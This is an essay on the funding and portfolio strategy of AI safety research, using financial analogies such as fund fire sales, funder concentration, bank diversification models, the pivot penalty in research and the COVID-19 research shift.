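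*Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"* (Bawa, 2026) points out that Citadel got rid of more than 80% of the risk within three weeks, although The Daily Upside described it as a steadier owner in no hurry to sell. The shares kept rising anyway. So it was enough for the rebound that Citadel could choose when to sell, even if it didn't believe in the trade for long.

Losses also reached firms that had not borrowed from the same banks or made quite the same bets. Jane Street, a trading firm that had invested in the fund, lost about $15 billion in July, partly through that stake and partly through bets on Asian shares. It was the firm's first losing month in about a decade. The firm then reduced risk in other strategies too, according to an internal note quoted in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). Aldridge and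 Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, use the fund's troubles to illustrate both a single firm's risk policy and crowding across firms. The crowding resembles August 2007, but the quant funds' positions were mostly hidden then, while many investors were following this fund closely.

### What the reported figures mean

Reports of the fund's size differ by a factor of more than four, partly because they measure different things at different times. The first three figures below come from the fund's regulatory filings, collected in *Situational Awareness LP* (2026).

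| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Money raised from 93 investors by March 2026, in the US fund only |
| $5.5 billion | Listed US holdings at the end of 2025 |
| $9.3 billion | Regulatory assets in a filing of March 2026, before subtracting debts |
| $16 billion | Shares sold to Citadel |
| Over $20 billion, or $24 billion | Size of the fund in most reports from July and August |
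| $45 billion | Peak capital, according to Roytburg |
| $10 billion | What remained after the sale |

The reported returns agree much better. A 439% gain turns $1 into $5.39, and July's 67% loss leaves $1.78, close to the 80% gain for the year that Aschenbrenner reported to investors. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports a 65% loss for the whole quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September, which are also consistent.

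If the fund had $10 billion left after losing 67%, it held about $30 billion of investors' money at the end of June, assuming that nobody added or withdrew much. A 67% loss on $45 billion would have left about $15 billion, so the $45 billion may include borrowed money.

The reported leverage is also doubtful. Roytburg writes that the fund was leveraged three to four times, but also that it borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital, which would be leverage of 4 to 5. Neither figure can apply to the whole fund, because some of its main shares fell by about 30%, which at leverage of 4 would be a loss of 120% of its capital. The debt probably applied to only part of the portfolio.

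None of this settled whether the essay was right. Investors in July doubted that AI spending would pay off soon, which is a different question from how fast AI was improving, and METR's November results still showed rapid progress. The rebound doesn't prove that the shares were good value either, since AI shares fell sharply again in October. Aschenbrenner may prove right about both. But each unit invested in the fund is now worth about a third of what it was in June, and would have to triple in value to recover.

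The fund's surviving holdings were mostly the ones it could not sell. *A $45 Billion AI Fund Just Got Liquidated Like a Crypto Trader* notes that nobody could reprice Anthropic overnight and demand cash against it. Research programmes always have this protection.

### How concentrated the funding is

Grantmakers are the nearest thing AI safety has to lenders, and the largest by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of the money it gives away comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table gives public estimates for it and ten other philanthropic funders.

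| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Coefficient's share was about 72% in 2025 and should be about 56% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the shares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. That number is 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, although the table covers eleven funders.

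These figures are rough. Some money is counted twice, because Coefficient gives to organisations that make grants themselves. The 2026 figure for Longview is double what it seems to have moved in the first half of the year, and the one for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess based on grants announced so far. If both turned out to be half as large, Coefficient's share would be 68%. Two of the smaller funders have no estimate for 2026. The totals also leave out government funding and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so they cover only philanthropy.

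Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a lower 2025 figure of $351 million for technical safety, security and building the field, up from $168 million in 2024. The higher estimate also counts a fund for other catastrophic risks, which may explain the difference. Even with the lower figure, Coefficient's share for 2025 is about 70%.

A small theory group with a single grant is vulnerable in the sense used in *Vulnerable Banks*, and Coefficient is systemic. If Coefficient halved its expected giving for 2026, the other ten funders would have to give 64% more to fill the gap. If it had halved its giving in 2025, they would have had to give 130% more.

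Groups that never took Coefficient's money could also suffer. If Coefficient had stopped funding altogether in 2025, organisations that together were receiving $554 million would have been competing for the remaining $154 million. A funder with many more strong applicants might well drop a group it had supported for years. The harm would spread through a shared pool of money, whereas in a fire sale it spreads through a shared price.

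Coefficient has so far been increasing its funding. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone. It gives shorter timelines as one reason for moving quickly, so it is reacting to much the same evidence as the organisations it supports. It is also preparing for new donors, who might make the field less dependent on it.

### New donors, same shares

Many of those new donors work at Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. In March, when the company was valued at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the co-founders' pledges at about $38 billion. With the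 same stakes, those pledges would now be worth around $150 billion, for all causes and not only AI safety.

It is unclear how much of this will arrive, or when. Very rich people often give little at first. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that his organisation had "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors are individuals making their own decisions.

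If the money for AI safety comes, much of it will depend on the price of AI shares. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. Some of the Facebook fortune behind Coefficient may still be in Meta, which is also spending heavily on AI. So a fall in AI shares could reduce several funders' budgets at once.

Suppose that five funders each give $20 million a year, and that each has a 10% chance of having to halve its giving in any year. If these cuts are independent, the chance that four or more funders halve their giving in the same year is about 0.05%. If four of them own the same shares and cut together, the chance is 10%. A single funder giving $100 million a year with the same risk would halve its giving just as often, so the field would be only a little safer with these five funders than with one.

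TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just as the need for checks grew. If shares instead fell because AI had stopped improving, the field would lose money as the danger receded, and donors with AI shares would have been richest when the danger was greatest. This is a reasonable argument for safety donors to hold such shares, but it relies on share prices following AI progress, and in July 2026 they fell because of worries about spending and borrowing costs.

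More donors may not mean more independent decisions either. Coefficient invites other donors to contribute to its funds, and busy Anthropic employees may be glad to let its staff choose the grants. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, warns that donors who share one worldview could end up funding organisations that already share it. Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots.

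Some organisations will refuse the new money. METR does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. This policy protects its judgement of the companies it tests, but leaves it with fewer possible funders, which can make it more dependent on those that remain.

### The FTX Future Fund

Safety organisations have lost a major funder before. The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of a foundation funded by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had committed fraud. Organisations that had been counting on promised grants did not receive them.

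This was a forced exit. Good and bad projects lost their money in the same week because they had the same donor. Nobody had reviewed the projects and found them weak, and no forecast about AI had changed.

Some grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because the people recovering assets for FTX's creditors clawed back grants. That made FTX's collapse worse than an ordinary funding cut and, in one respect, closer to a margin call. A group might have had enough savings to run for a year, half of them from the Future Fund. If it had to set that half aside in case of a claim, it could plan on only six months, even though its bank balance had not changed.

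A crash in AI shares should be milder than the FTX collapse. Anthropic has real products and revenue, and the writer Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from equity that employees had earned legitimately. Organisations would lose future grants but keep past ones. However, a fall in AI shares could affect Anthropic's founders, hundreds of its employees and the OpenAI Foundation at the same time, whereas the Future Fund was only one donor.

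### Why research has no margin calls

A grantmaker has no daily price or leverage limit to act on, so it usually reconsiders a research group only when a grant is due for renewal, and groups' grants run out at different times. Even a funder that lost half its wealth in a month would still have to decide which groups to drop, and it could consider the quality of their work.

Multi-year grants slow the loss of funding further. Suppose that a funder stops making new grants but pays what it has promised, and that its existing grants have evenly spaced end dates. If all the grants last one year, grantees lose half of their income from the funder within six months. If the grants last three years, they lose only a sixth in that time and a third within a year. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68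 million over three years for Epoch AI.

The spiral does not carry over either, because a research group that closes leaves the others with fewer rivals for grants and more people to hire. Closures could still cause more closures if they frightened other donors or made good researchers leave the field, but this would depend on people's reactions and would happen much more slowly than a fall in a share price.

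So a shock to a large funder could end many programmes for reasons unrelated to their merit, though this would take months or years. How many would survive depends partly on their fixed costs, which make a group more vulnerable to a shock, somewhat as debt does for a fund. A group with costs of $5 million a year and savings of $5 million can last a year without income. If a generous grant lets it grow to $15 million a year and it saves nothing more, the same savings last four months. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and Coefficient is encouraging its strongest grantees to make bigger plans. This growth may let the field do much more, but the field will also have more salaries to pay if the money stops.

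## How spreading bets within each organisation can make them all alike

An organisation that fears backing the wrong research programme can protect itself by running several, much as investors diversify by buying many different shares. But diversification by each member of a group can conflict with diversity across the group, which requires members to hold different bets from one another. If ten investors each put half their money into shares and half into bonds, all ten are diversified, but the group has no diversity, so they all gain and lose on the same days.

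### Two banks and two assets

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) models this conflict with two banks and two assets with independent returns. A bank fails if its holdings do badly enough, and society bears an extra cost if both banks fail at once. Spreading money over both assets makes each bank safer but makes a joint failure more likely.

Suppose the loss on each asset is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a bank fails if it loses more than 0.9. If one bank holds the first asset and the other holds the second, each fails 10% of the time. Both fail in 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1).

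If both banks split their money equally, each loses the average of the two losses, *L₁* and *L₂*. They fail when

(L₁ + L₂)/2 > 0.9, or L₁ + L₂ > 1.8

Every possible pair of losses is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The pairs that add up to more than 1.8 fill a triangle in one corner, with two sides of 0.2, so its area is

½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

Each bank now fails only 2% of the time, but the two always fail together, so the chance of joint failure has doubled from 1% to 2%. One of the added cases is a loss of 0.85 on the first asset and 0.97 on the second, where a bank that held only the first asset would have survived.

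When banks all split their money in the same way, joint failure can never become less likely, because if both assets lose more than 0.9 then so does their average. But splitting can make each bank more likely to fail. *How dark is the dark side of diversification?* (Cadenas, Gzyl and Park, 2020) shows that spreading protects a bank in this model only if it would have less than an even chance of failing with a single asset. If the limit were 0.3 instead of 0.9, a bank with one asset would fail 70% of the time and a bank with both would fail 82% of the time. Spreading pulls results towards the average, which helps a bank that only has to avoid a disaster but harms anyone who needs an unusually good result, as ambitious researchers often do.

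Studies of American banks have found both effects. *Does the Geographic Expansion of Bank Assets Reduce Risk?* (2016) reports that expanding into new cities made the average banking group materially safer, apparently because it depended less on any one local economy. In *Bank Geographic Diversification and Systemic Risk*, Chu, Deng and colleagues (2020) took advantage of states opening their borders to outside banks at different times, which helps to separate the effects of expansion from banks' reasons for expanding. They found that expansion increased the risk to the financial system, partly by making banks' assets more alike. The increase was larger for banks from states whose economies moved less closely with the national one, which makes sense if these banks had been the most distinctive before they expanded.

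### What a joint failure costs

Joint failure matters so much in markets because a failed bank has to sell its assets. If only one bank fails, the other can buy them and will pay close to what they are worth. If both fail, the buyers are outsiders who know the business less well or have little cash.

Suppose each bank's assets are worth 100, a healthy bank would pay 95 for them, and outsiders would pay 50. If one bank fails, the loss is 5, and if both fail together, the total loss is 100. The table compares several ways of dividing the money, with the two banks favouring different assets, using Cadenas and colleagues' formulas.

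| Each bank's split between the assets | Each bank fails | Both fail | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 0 | 10% | 1% | 1.90 |
| 90 to 10 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.56 |
| 80 to 20 | 3.1% | 1.25% | 1.44 |
| 50 to 50 | 2% | 2% | 2.00 |

Complete specialisation is slightly better than an even split, but a split of 80 to 20 beats both. A little spreading gives each bank most of the protection and leaves the two banks quite different. If outsiders paid 60, the even split would cost 1.60 and complete specialisation 1.70, so the even split would be the better of those two.

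The best split depends on *K*, the extra cost of a joint failure beyond that of two separate ones, counted in single failures. Here *K* is (100 − 10)/5, or 18. Each bank should put into its less favoured asset a share of

r = (√(1 + K) − 1) / K

which is 19% in this case. The share is a third when *K* is 3 and a tenth when *K* is 80. Above 80, each bank should hold only one asset. Wagner reached a similar conclusion in more general terms: if joint failures are costly enough, the best amount of diversification may be arbitrarily low.

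Investors have some reason of their own to hold different portfolios. In *Systemic liquidation risk and the diversity-diversification trade-off*, Wagner (2011) modelled investors who may have to sell and who get worse prices if others are selling too. These investors choose different portfolios, even though this means giving up some of the benefits of spreading their money. In a 2008 talk on the same idea, *The Risk of Joint Liquidation and Portfolio Choice*, Wagner described a market in which some investors hold a single asset and, after selling costs, do as well on average as those who spread their money. Assets that many of these investors hold trade at a discount, so the price partly reflects the risk that they will sell together.

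Even so, investors' own choices may not give the best result for everybody. *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation* (Wagner, 2009) models a large number of banks. A bank that moves towards the average portfolio becomes more like most of the others, which makes their failures costlier, but less like the banks at the far end of the range. Banks can therefore end up too similar or too different.

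The best arrangement for society depends on the damage bank failures do. Wagner finds that if each sale to outsiders wastes a fixed amount, however many banks are selling, all banks should hold the same fully diversified portfolio, because this minimises failures. If many failures together also stop firms from borrowing, more variety may be better.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes the dilemma this problem creates for a regulator. Each bank wants to reduce its own chance of failing, but the regulator worries more about many banks failing together, because the damage to the economy grows faster than the number of failures. In the paper's models, the expected damage depends largely on how much risk the banks take and how much their holdings differ. The paper suggests encouraging banks to diversify in different ways from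 one another.

This is easier with more than two assets. With four independent assets like those above, one bank can split its money between two of them and the other bank can split its money between the remaining two. Each bank fails 2% of the time, as before, but both fail together only 0.04% of the time. If both banks instead spread their money equally over all four assets, each fails about 0.11% of the time, and they always fail together. That makes each bank much safer, but joint failure almost three times as likely.

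Capponi and Weber (2019), in *Systemic Portfolio Diversification*, found a similar trade-off among banks that sell assets to control their leverage. Less overlap between banks' holdings may make a bank more likely to have to sell, but makes a widespread sell-off less likely. They also found that differences in how much banks borrow help, because they give banks a stronger incentive to hold different assets.

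Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but doubt that it should discourage diversification. They argue that a regulator who measures risk by value-at-risk would usually want banks to spread their money. They also point out that the two banks' combined position is the same whether they specialise or split, with a total loss of *L₁* + *L₂* in the example above. This limits Wagner's argument, because how the banks share a loss matters only if the failure of one or both has further effects. But banks can fail, and a measure of their combined losses alone would not capture the lack of a buyer when both do.

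### Ten organisations and two arrival dates

A hypothetical field has ten safety organisations with ten researchers each. Powerful AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and work aimed at one date is useless if AI arrives at the other. Every organisation could assign five people to each date, or five organisations could work only on early arrival and the other five only on late arrival. Either way, 50 researchers will have worked on the right date, and if their results simply add up, the two arrangements do equally well.

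The size of the teams can change this. Suppose a team of ten has a 30% chance of producing something that works if its date is the right one. With five such teams, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

If a team of five has half the chance, 15%, then the chance that at least one of ten such teams succeeds is about 80%, which is nearly the same. That figure drops to 65% if each small team has only a 10% chance, and rises to 89% if each has a 20% chance. Specialisation is therefore most useful for work that needs a large team, such as expensive experiments.

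All these figures assume that the teams succeed or fail independently. That is doubtful if the organisations divided their effort identically because they read the same forecasts and reasoned in the same way, since they may well have chosen the same projects too. If the ten small teams all follow one plan with a 15% chance of working, the chance of any success drops from 80% to 15%. Specialists can also copy each other, so giving organisations different dates is not enough if they all use techniques with the same weaknesses.

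Research has no real equivalent of the missing buyer in a fire sale. If every organisation closed at once, nobody would be left to hire their staff, but the effect would be much weaker. The harm from a joint failure depends mainly on how many successes the field needs.

### How many programmes have to succeed

For some problems, one success may be enough. If a single team found a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, every developer could copy it. Other problems require many successes at once. If several companies each build AI that could cause a catastrophe, all of them need working safeguards.

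The two-bank model leads to opposite conclusions in these cases. In the table, a reliable programme would fail 10% of the time and an ambitious one 70%, if it were its organisation's only programme.

| | Two specialists | Two organisations with the same even split |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable programmes, at least one organisation succeeds | 99% | 98% |
| Reliable programmes, both succeed | 81% | 98% |
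| Ambitious programmes, at least one organisation succeeds | 51% | 18% |
| Ambitious programmes, both succeed | 9% | 18% |

If only one organisation has to succeed, specialists do better, by a small margin for reliable work and a large one for ambitious work. Identical organisations do better at either kind of work if both have to succeed, because their successes coincide.

The model assumes that a good result in one half of an organisation makes up for a bad result in the other. This is reasonable for a bank, and perhaps for an organisation's reputation, but less so for its research, because a successful policy campaign doesn't repair a safeguard that fails. The table therefore probably overstates the harm that splitting does to ambitious research, where one excellent result can be valuable by itself.

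While researchers are still looking for a method that solves a problem, they benefit from trying different ones. Once they have a well-tested method, it may be better for every company to use it than for each to invent its own.

A field may also need work in every area. Preparing for both early and late arrival might require emergency policy, safeguards for current models, basic theory, new institutions and the training of new researchers. If ten specialist organisations each chose one of these five areas at random, the chance that at least one area would be left empty is 48%. If each organisation covered all five, none would be empty, but each organisation would have only two people per area. Specialists can avoid both problems if they see what the others are doing before they choose.

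Specialists would do even worse if they all chose the most likely date. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, divided one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term. The forecast gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. If every organisation had prepared only for the most likely term, the field would have had a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one. Kokotajlo has since forecast earlier dates, but the same problem arises whenever no single period is very likely.

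### Specialising without disagreeing

People who agree exactly about when AI will arrive can still have reason to prepare for different dates. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney argues that people should specialise according to their position. Someone who already works at a leading AI company or in an important government job can act quickly, so they should concentrate on very short timelines. A secondary-school student has little influence now but may have much more in fifteen years, and should concentrate on longer ones.

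Suppose that in a year the company employee could produce 10 units of work that is useful if advanced AI arrives early, or 2 units that are useful if it arrives late, and the student could produce 1 or 6. If each divides their time equally, together they produce 5.5 units for early arrival and 4 for late arrival. If the employee works only on early arrival and the student only on late arrival, they produce 10 units for early arrival and 6 for late. The field is then better prepared for both dates, without anyone changing their forecast.

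Delaney also matches kinds of work to timelines. Policy work inside AI companies can produce results very soon, while policy work in China or in middle powers matters more if AI takes longer to arrive. Building the safety community also needs time. Work on US government policy is useful under almost all timelines, so the people doing it have less need to choose between them. Delaney leans towards planning for a date somewhat earlier than the median, perhaps the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. If every organisation followed only that advice, they would all be planning for the same date again, so the advice to specialise matters just as much.

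Ord reaches a similar position with longer timelines. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin in July 2026, he gave a median of 2038 and favoured specialisation across a shared portfolio. An organisation can reasonably bet on one period, as long as it doesn't treat the bet as certain or let everyone else make the same one. In the essay, Ord uses the example of a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would probably be in time. METR's report on Anthropic came out after both the essay and the interview, and someone who now expects transformative AI in 2027 would judge the book differently.

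Nobody seems to know how the field divides its effort between possible dates for AI's arrival. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and be betting on it, but says the full range of work is hard to see. Delaney suggests that somebody should analyse how the effort is divided. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a table with a row for each kind of work, a column for each timeline, and a rough estimate of the work's value in each cell. Comparing the table with current spending would show where valuable work lacks people. The reader also hoped to find work that is valuable under every timeline, which would suit anyone who is very uncertain about timelines. Choosing such work is sensible for one person, but if every uncertain person chose it, they would all end up doing the same work.

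### Small teams and their funders

Many small safety organisations have to specialise. A group of four people, for example, can hardly run one programme in case advanced AI arrives early and another in case it arrives late. Large organisations, company safety teams and funders can split their effort, so they can become alike by all splitting it in the same way. Small groups can also become alike if they all specialise in the same fashionable area or choose the same compromise project.

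Specialising is also riskier for the organisation itself. In the example of the ten organisations, a group that works only on late arrival has a 50% chance that all its work will be irrelevant, while a group that splits its effort always has something relevant to show. A manager may prefer to split for that reason alone, even if the field would gain from specialisation. The manager would then be choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does most good, which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists as a mistake.

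Funders can take on much of this risk because they can spread the bets themselves, just as a shareholder who owns many companies doesn't need each one to run several businesses. If a funder gives $1 million to each of the ten specialists, $5 million will go to the right date, whichever it is. The same amount would go to the right date if all ten organisations split their effort, so backing specialists adds no risk for the funder, except that any one of them might be badly run.

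But the funder should judge each specialist by whether its work would have been useful if the date it prepared for had come. At least half of the specialists will have prepared for a date that never came, and a funder that reviews each grant separately may regard them as failures. If it does, organisations will learn that it is safer to do a little of everything, and the funder will end up with ten similar grantees. The staff also need some protection, since a researcher usually has only one job and can't spread the risk as a funder can.

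## What it costs to leave a line of research and return to it

An investor who sells shares too soon can usually buy them back within days. Suppose a fund sells $100 million of shares at an average of 1% below the market price, then pays 1% above it to buy them back a week later. The mistake costs the fund about $2 million, plus any rise in the share price during that week. Funds that sold just before the rebound of August 2007 missed a large gain, but they could still buy back the same shares. Another investor can also take over a position and keep it, as Citadel did with many of the Situational Awareness fund's shares. But when a funder or director closes a research programme, the staff take other jobs, and anyone who wants to restart it has to assemble a team again.

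### Bargains that few people buy

Even in markets, money can be slow to return. *Slow Moving Capital* (Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino, 2007) examines convertible bonds, which owners can exchange for shares in the issuing company. Traders can estimate such a bond's value from the prices of the company's other securities, so they can tell when it is cheap. In early 2005, after a year of low returns, investors withdrew more than 20% of the capital in hedge funds specialising in these bonds. The funds sold bonds to repay investors, prices fell, and the losses led to more withdrawals. By mid-May the typical bond cost 2.7% less than its estimated value. With typical leverage of about 3, this discount was enough to explain most of the 7.2% that the funds had lost since January.

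Multi-strategy funds seemed well placed to buy, since they can move money to whichever strategy looks best. Mitchell and colleagues examined 27 that already owned convertible bonds. These funds together held 36% more by the end of 2005, but one fund accounted for most of the increase, and more than half had reduced their holdings by autumn 2006. Two large funds reportedly replaced their convertible-bond traders after the losses. Large funds that had owned no convertible bonds bought hardly any. A fund with plenty of cash still needs traders who understand the bonds, and managers who will trust those traders after a bad quarter. Mitchell and Pulvino found that in 2008, too, even investors with money available were slow to buy clearly mispriced securities.

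*Asset Price Dynamics with Slow-Moving Capital* (Duffie, 2010) describes the same pattern in other markets. The price drops sharply because few investors are both watching and able to buy at that moment. It recovers as others notice the bargain, raise money or finish negotiating. The first three cases in the table come from Mitchell and colleagues, and the last two come from Duffie.

| Market | What happened | Effect on prices | Recovery |
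|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover targets, 1987 | Trading desks made losses and sold | Gap between offer and share price grew from 3.3% to 15.1% | Several months |
| Convertible bonds, 1998 | Long-Term Capital Management sold, then other funds did | Discount of more than 4% | Several months |
| Convertible bonds, 2005 | Investors withdrew from specialist funds | Discount of 2.7% | During 2006 |
| Shares leaving the S&P 500, 1990s | Index funds had to sell | Fall of about 14% | About 60 days |
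| Catastrophe insurance | Disasters used up insurers' capital | Premiums swung by as much as 50% | Many months or years |

After a hurricane, premiums for aviation and marine insurance tend to rise along with those for hurricane insurance. This suggests that insurers are short of capital, though they might also charge more for hurricane insurance because they have learned that hurricanes are more likely than they thought.

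In 1987 the trading desks kept selling takeover targets for the rest of October, even though the stock market had rebounded by 5% and Congress had signalled that it would drop the bill that first alarmed them. Many of the desks then closed. The few investors who bought at those prices, including Warren Buffett, earned excellent returns over the next year. Mitchell and colleagues think such opportunities last partly because it is expensive to keep money, infrastructure and talent idle until one comes along. A research programme consists largely of talent, so this part of their explanation applies to it more strongly than the rest.

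### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured what happens to researchers' work when they change direction. They used about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, and 1.8 million US patents. For each paper, they compared the journals in its reference list with the journals that the same researcher had cited before:

pivot = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

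where *a* and *b* are lists of how often the new paper and the earlier work cite each journal. A pivot of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no journals in common. If a researcher has always cited two journals equally, and a new paper cites one of them and one unfamiliar journal equally, the pivot is 0.5.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots met that standard, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it grew over five decades.

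In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. If work in a new area takes longer to win recognition, early citations will understate its value. The study's measure would also be hard to apply to AI safety, where many researchers publish on websites and forums and cite few journals.

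### Paying scientists to change direction

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly fund projects that scientists propose themselves, but sometimes set aside money for a topic they choose and invite applications. NIH staff often use these invitations to fill gaps where they have no active grants, much as a safety funder might try to revive an abandoned field. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on.

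Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, which estimated that scientists would need four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, to make a small change of direction. Those figures imply a starting budget of about $330,000. A small change here means one standard deviation on a scale of similarity between projects. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. By this estimate, the scientist would need the prospect of four times as much money to choose the typical project over the very similar one, although an outsider might hardly notice the difference.

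Familiarity with the topic affected who applied much more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the invited topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Some of the cost is equipment, since a single laboratory instrument can cost more than $100,000. A theorist in AI safety needs no such instrument, so the dollar figure should not apply. Myers also lists specialised knowledge, a liking for one's own subject, and the influence of colleagues, which probably do apply. Targeted funding can be worthwhile despite high switching costs. Myers reports in the published paper that the scientists who pursued targeted grants seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to more than repay the extra cost.

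Funding may also change research less than funders intend. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared descriptions of health projects funded by the European Union and the NIH with the papers that came out of them. Strategic funding had clearly changed the projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. A funder trying to bring researchers back to an abandoned safety agenda should therefore look at what they produce as well as what they propose.

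### Who chooses to move

Researchers who change direction may do so because their work is going badly, in which case their later papers might have done poorly even if they had stayed. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined researchers who were pushed to move by outside events. Some had built on another team's paper that a journal later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that was unrelated to their own ability. These researchers also faced a penalty.

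*Become a better you* (2021) seems to contradict this. It compares each scientist's early papers with their later ones and finds that those who changed direction more were more likely to gain citations. But scientists whose early papers got little notice have the most room to improve and the most reason to leave. A scientist can also gain citations just by moving to a busier field, whereas Hill and colleagues compared papers only within the same field and year. Both results could be right if many people who choose when to leave do well, while those who have to leave do badly. When a safety organisation reassigns a whole team after a new forecast, few of the researchers have chosen when to leave.

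Changing discipline can be a disadvantage even before a research career begins. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes are less likely to get in if they are changing discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. Among those who enrol, people who changed discipline are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so admissions committees may have some reason for caution.

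These studies mostly cover people entering new fields rather than returning to ones they know. A theorist who spends a year on experiments and then returns will remember most of the theory, and may have learned something useful. Restarting a line of research is probably much harder when the original researchers have left permanently and others have to replace them.

### The pandemic as a shared signal

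In early 2020, researchers all over the world had the same urgent and valid reason to study coronaviruses. According to *Collateral damage*, the number of papers on them rose from an average of 900 a year between 2015 and 2019 to more than 40,000 in 2020 and nearly 63,000 in 2021.

The benefits were enormous. Britain's RECOVERY trial started in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Vaccines followed within the year. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from COVID-19 in their first year of use. That figure comes from a mathematical model, but saving even a tenth as many lives would outweigh many delayed papers.

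Biomedical research on subjects unrelated to COVID-19 declined in 2020. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) compared 3.6 million biomedical papers from 2019 and 2020, sorted by some 28,000 subject headings. It scored each heading by the share of its 2020 papers that also concerned COVID-19, which was 96% for "ageusia", the loss of taste. Output on closely related subjects rose about 6.5 times, while output on unrelated ones fell by 10% to 12%. Publications on clinical trials fell by 24%. By July 2020, researchers or their sponsors had suspended about 1,200 trials.

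It is less clear how much of this fall came from researchers switching to COVID-19. The method can show that COVID-related subjects grew far more than others, but the fall in other subjects also reflects the other disruptions of 2020, including closed laboratories and hospitals with no room for trials. *Collateral damage* found that publication rates fell about as much outside medicine as within it. If switching had been the main cause, rates should have fallen more in medicine, where researchers could move to COVID-19 more easily.

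Early work on the virus was often weak as well. *Competing with a pandemic* found that three leading medical journals published no randomised trials of COVID-19 treatments between February and April 2020. Most of what they published in those months described single patients or small groups. Medical journals then retracted four prominent COVID-19 articles within about a month. The need for speed made some of this unavoidable, since doctors needed any information they could get.

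Hill and colleagues found the pivot penalty here too. Papers on COVID-19 were cited far more than other papers, but those by researchers who had come from distant subjects did worse than the rest. Earlier experience also mattered for the vaccines. Several of them relied on a way of stabilising the virus's spike protein that a few specialists had worked out while studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Those specialists belonged to the small field that had been producing 900 papers a year.

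### What remains after a programme closes

Published papers, code and data survive a closure, but some stay useful longer than others. Code stops working as the software around it changes, and measurements of one AI model lose much of their interest when companies replace that model. Slow theoretical work is the easiest kind to set aside in this respect, because a mathematical proof is still valid ten years later.

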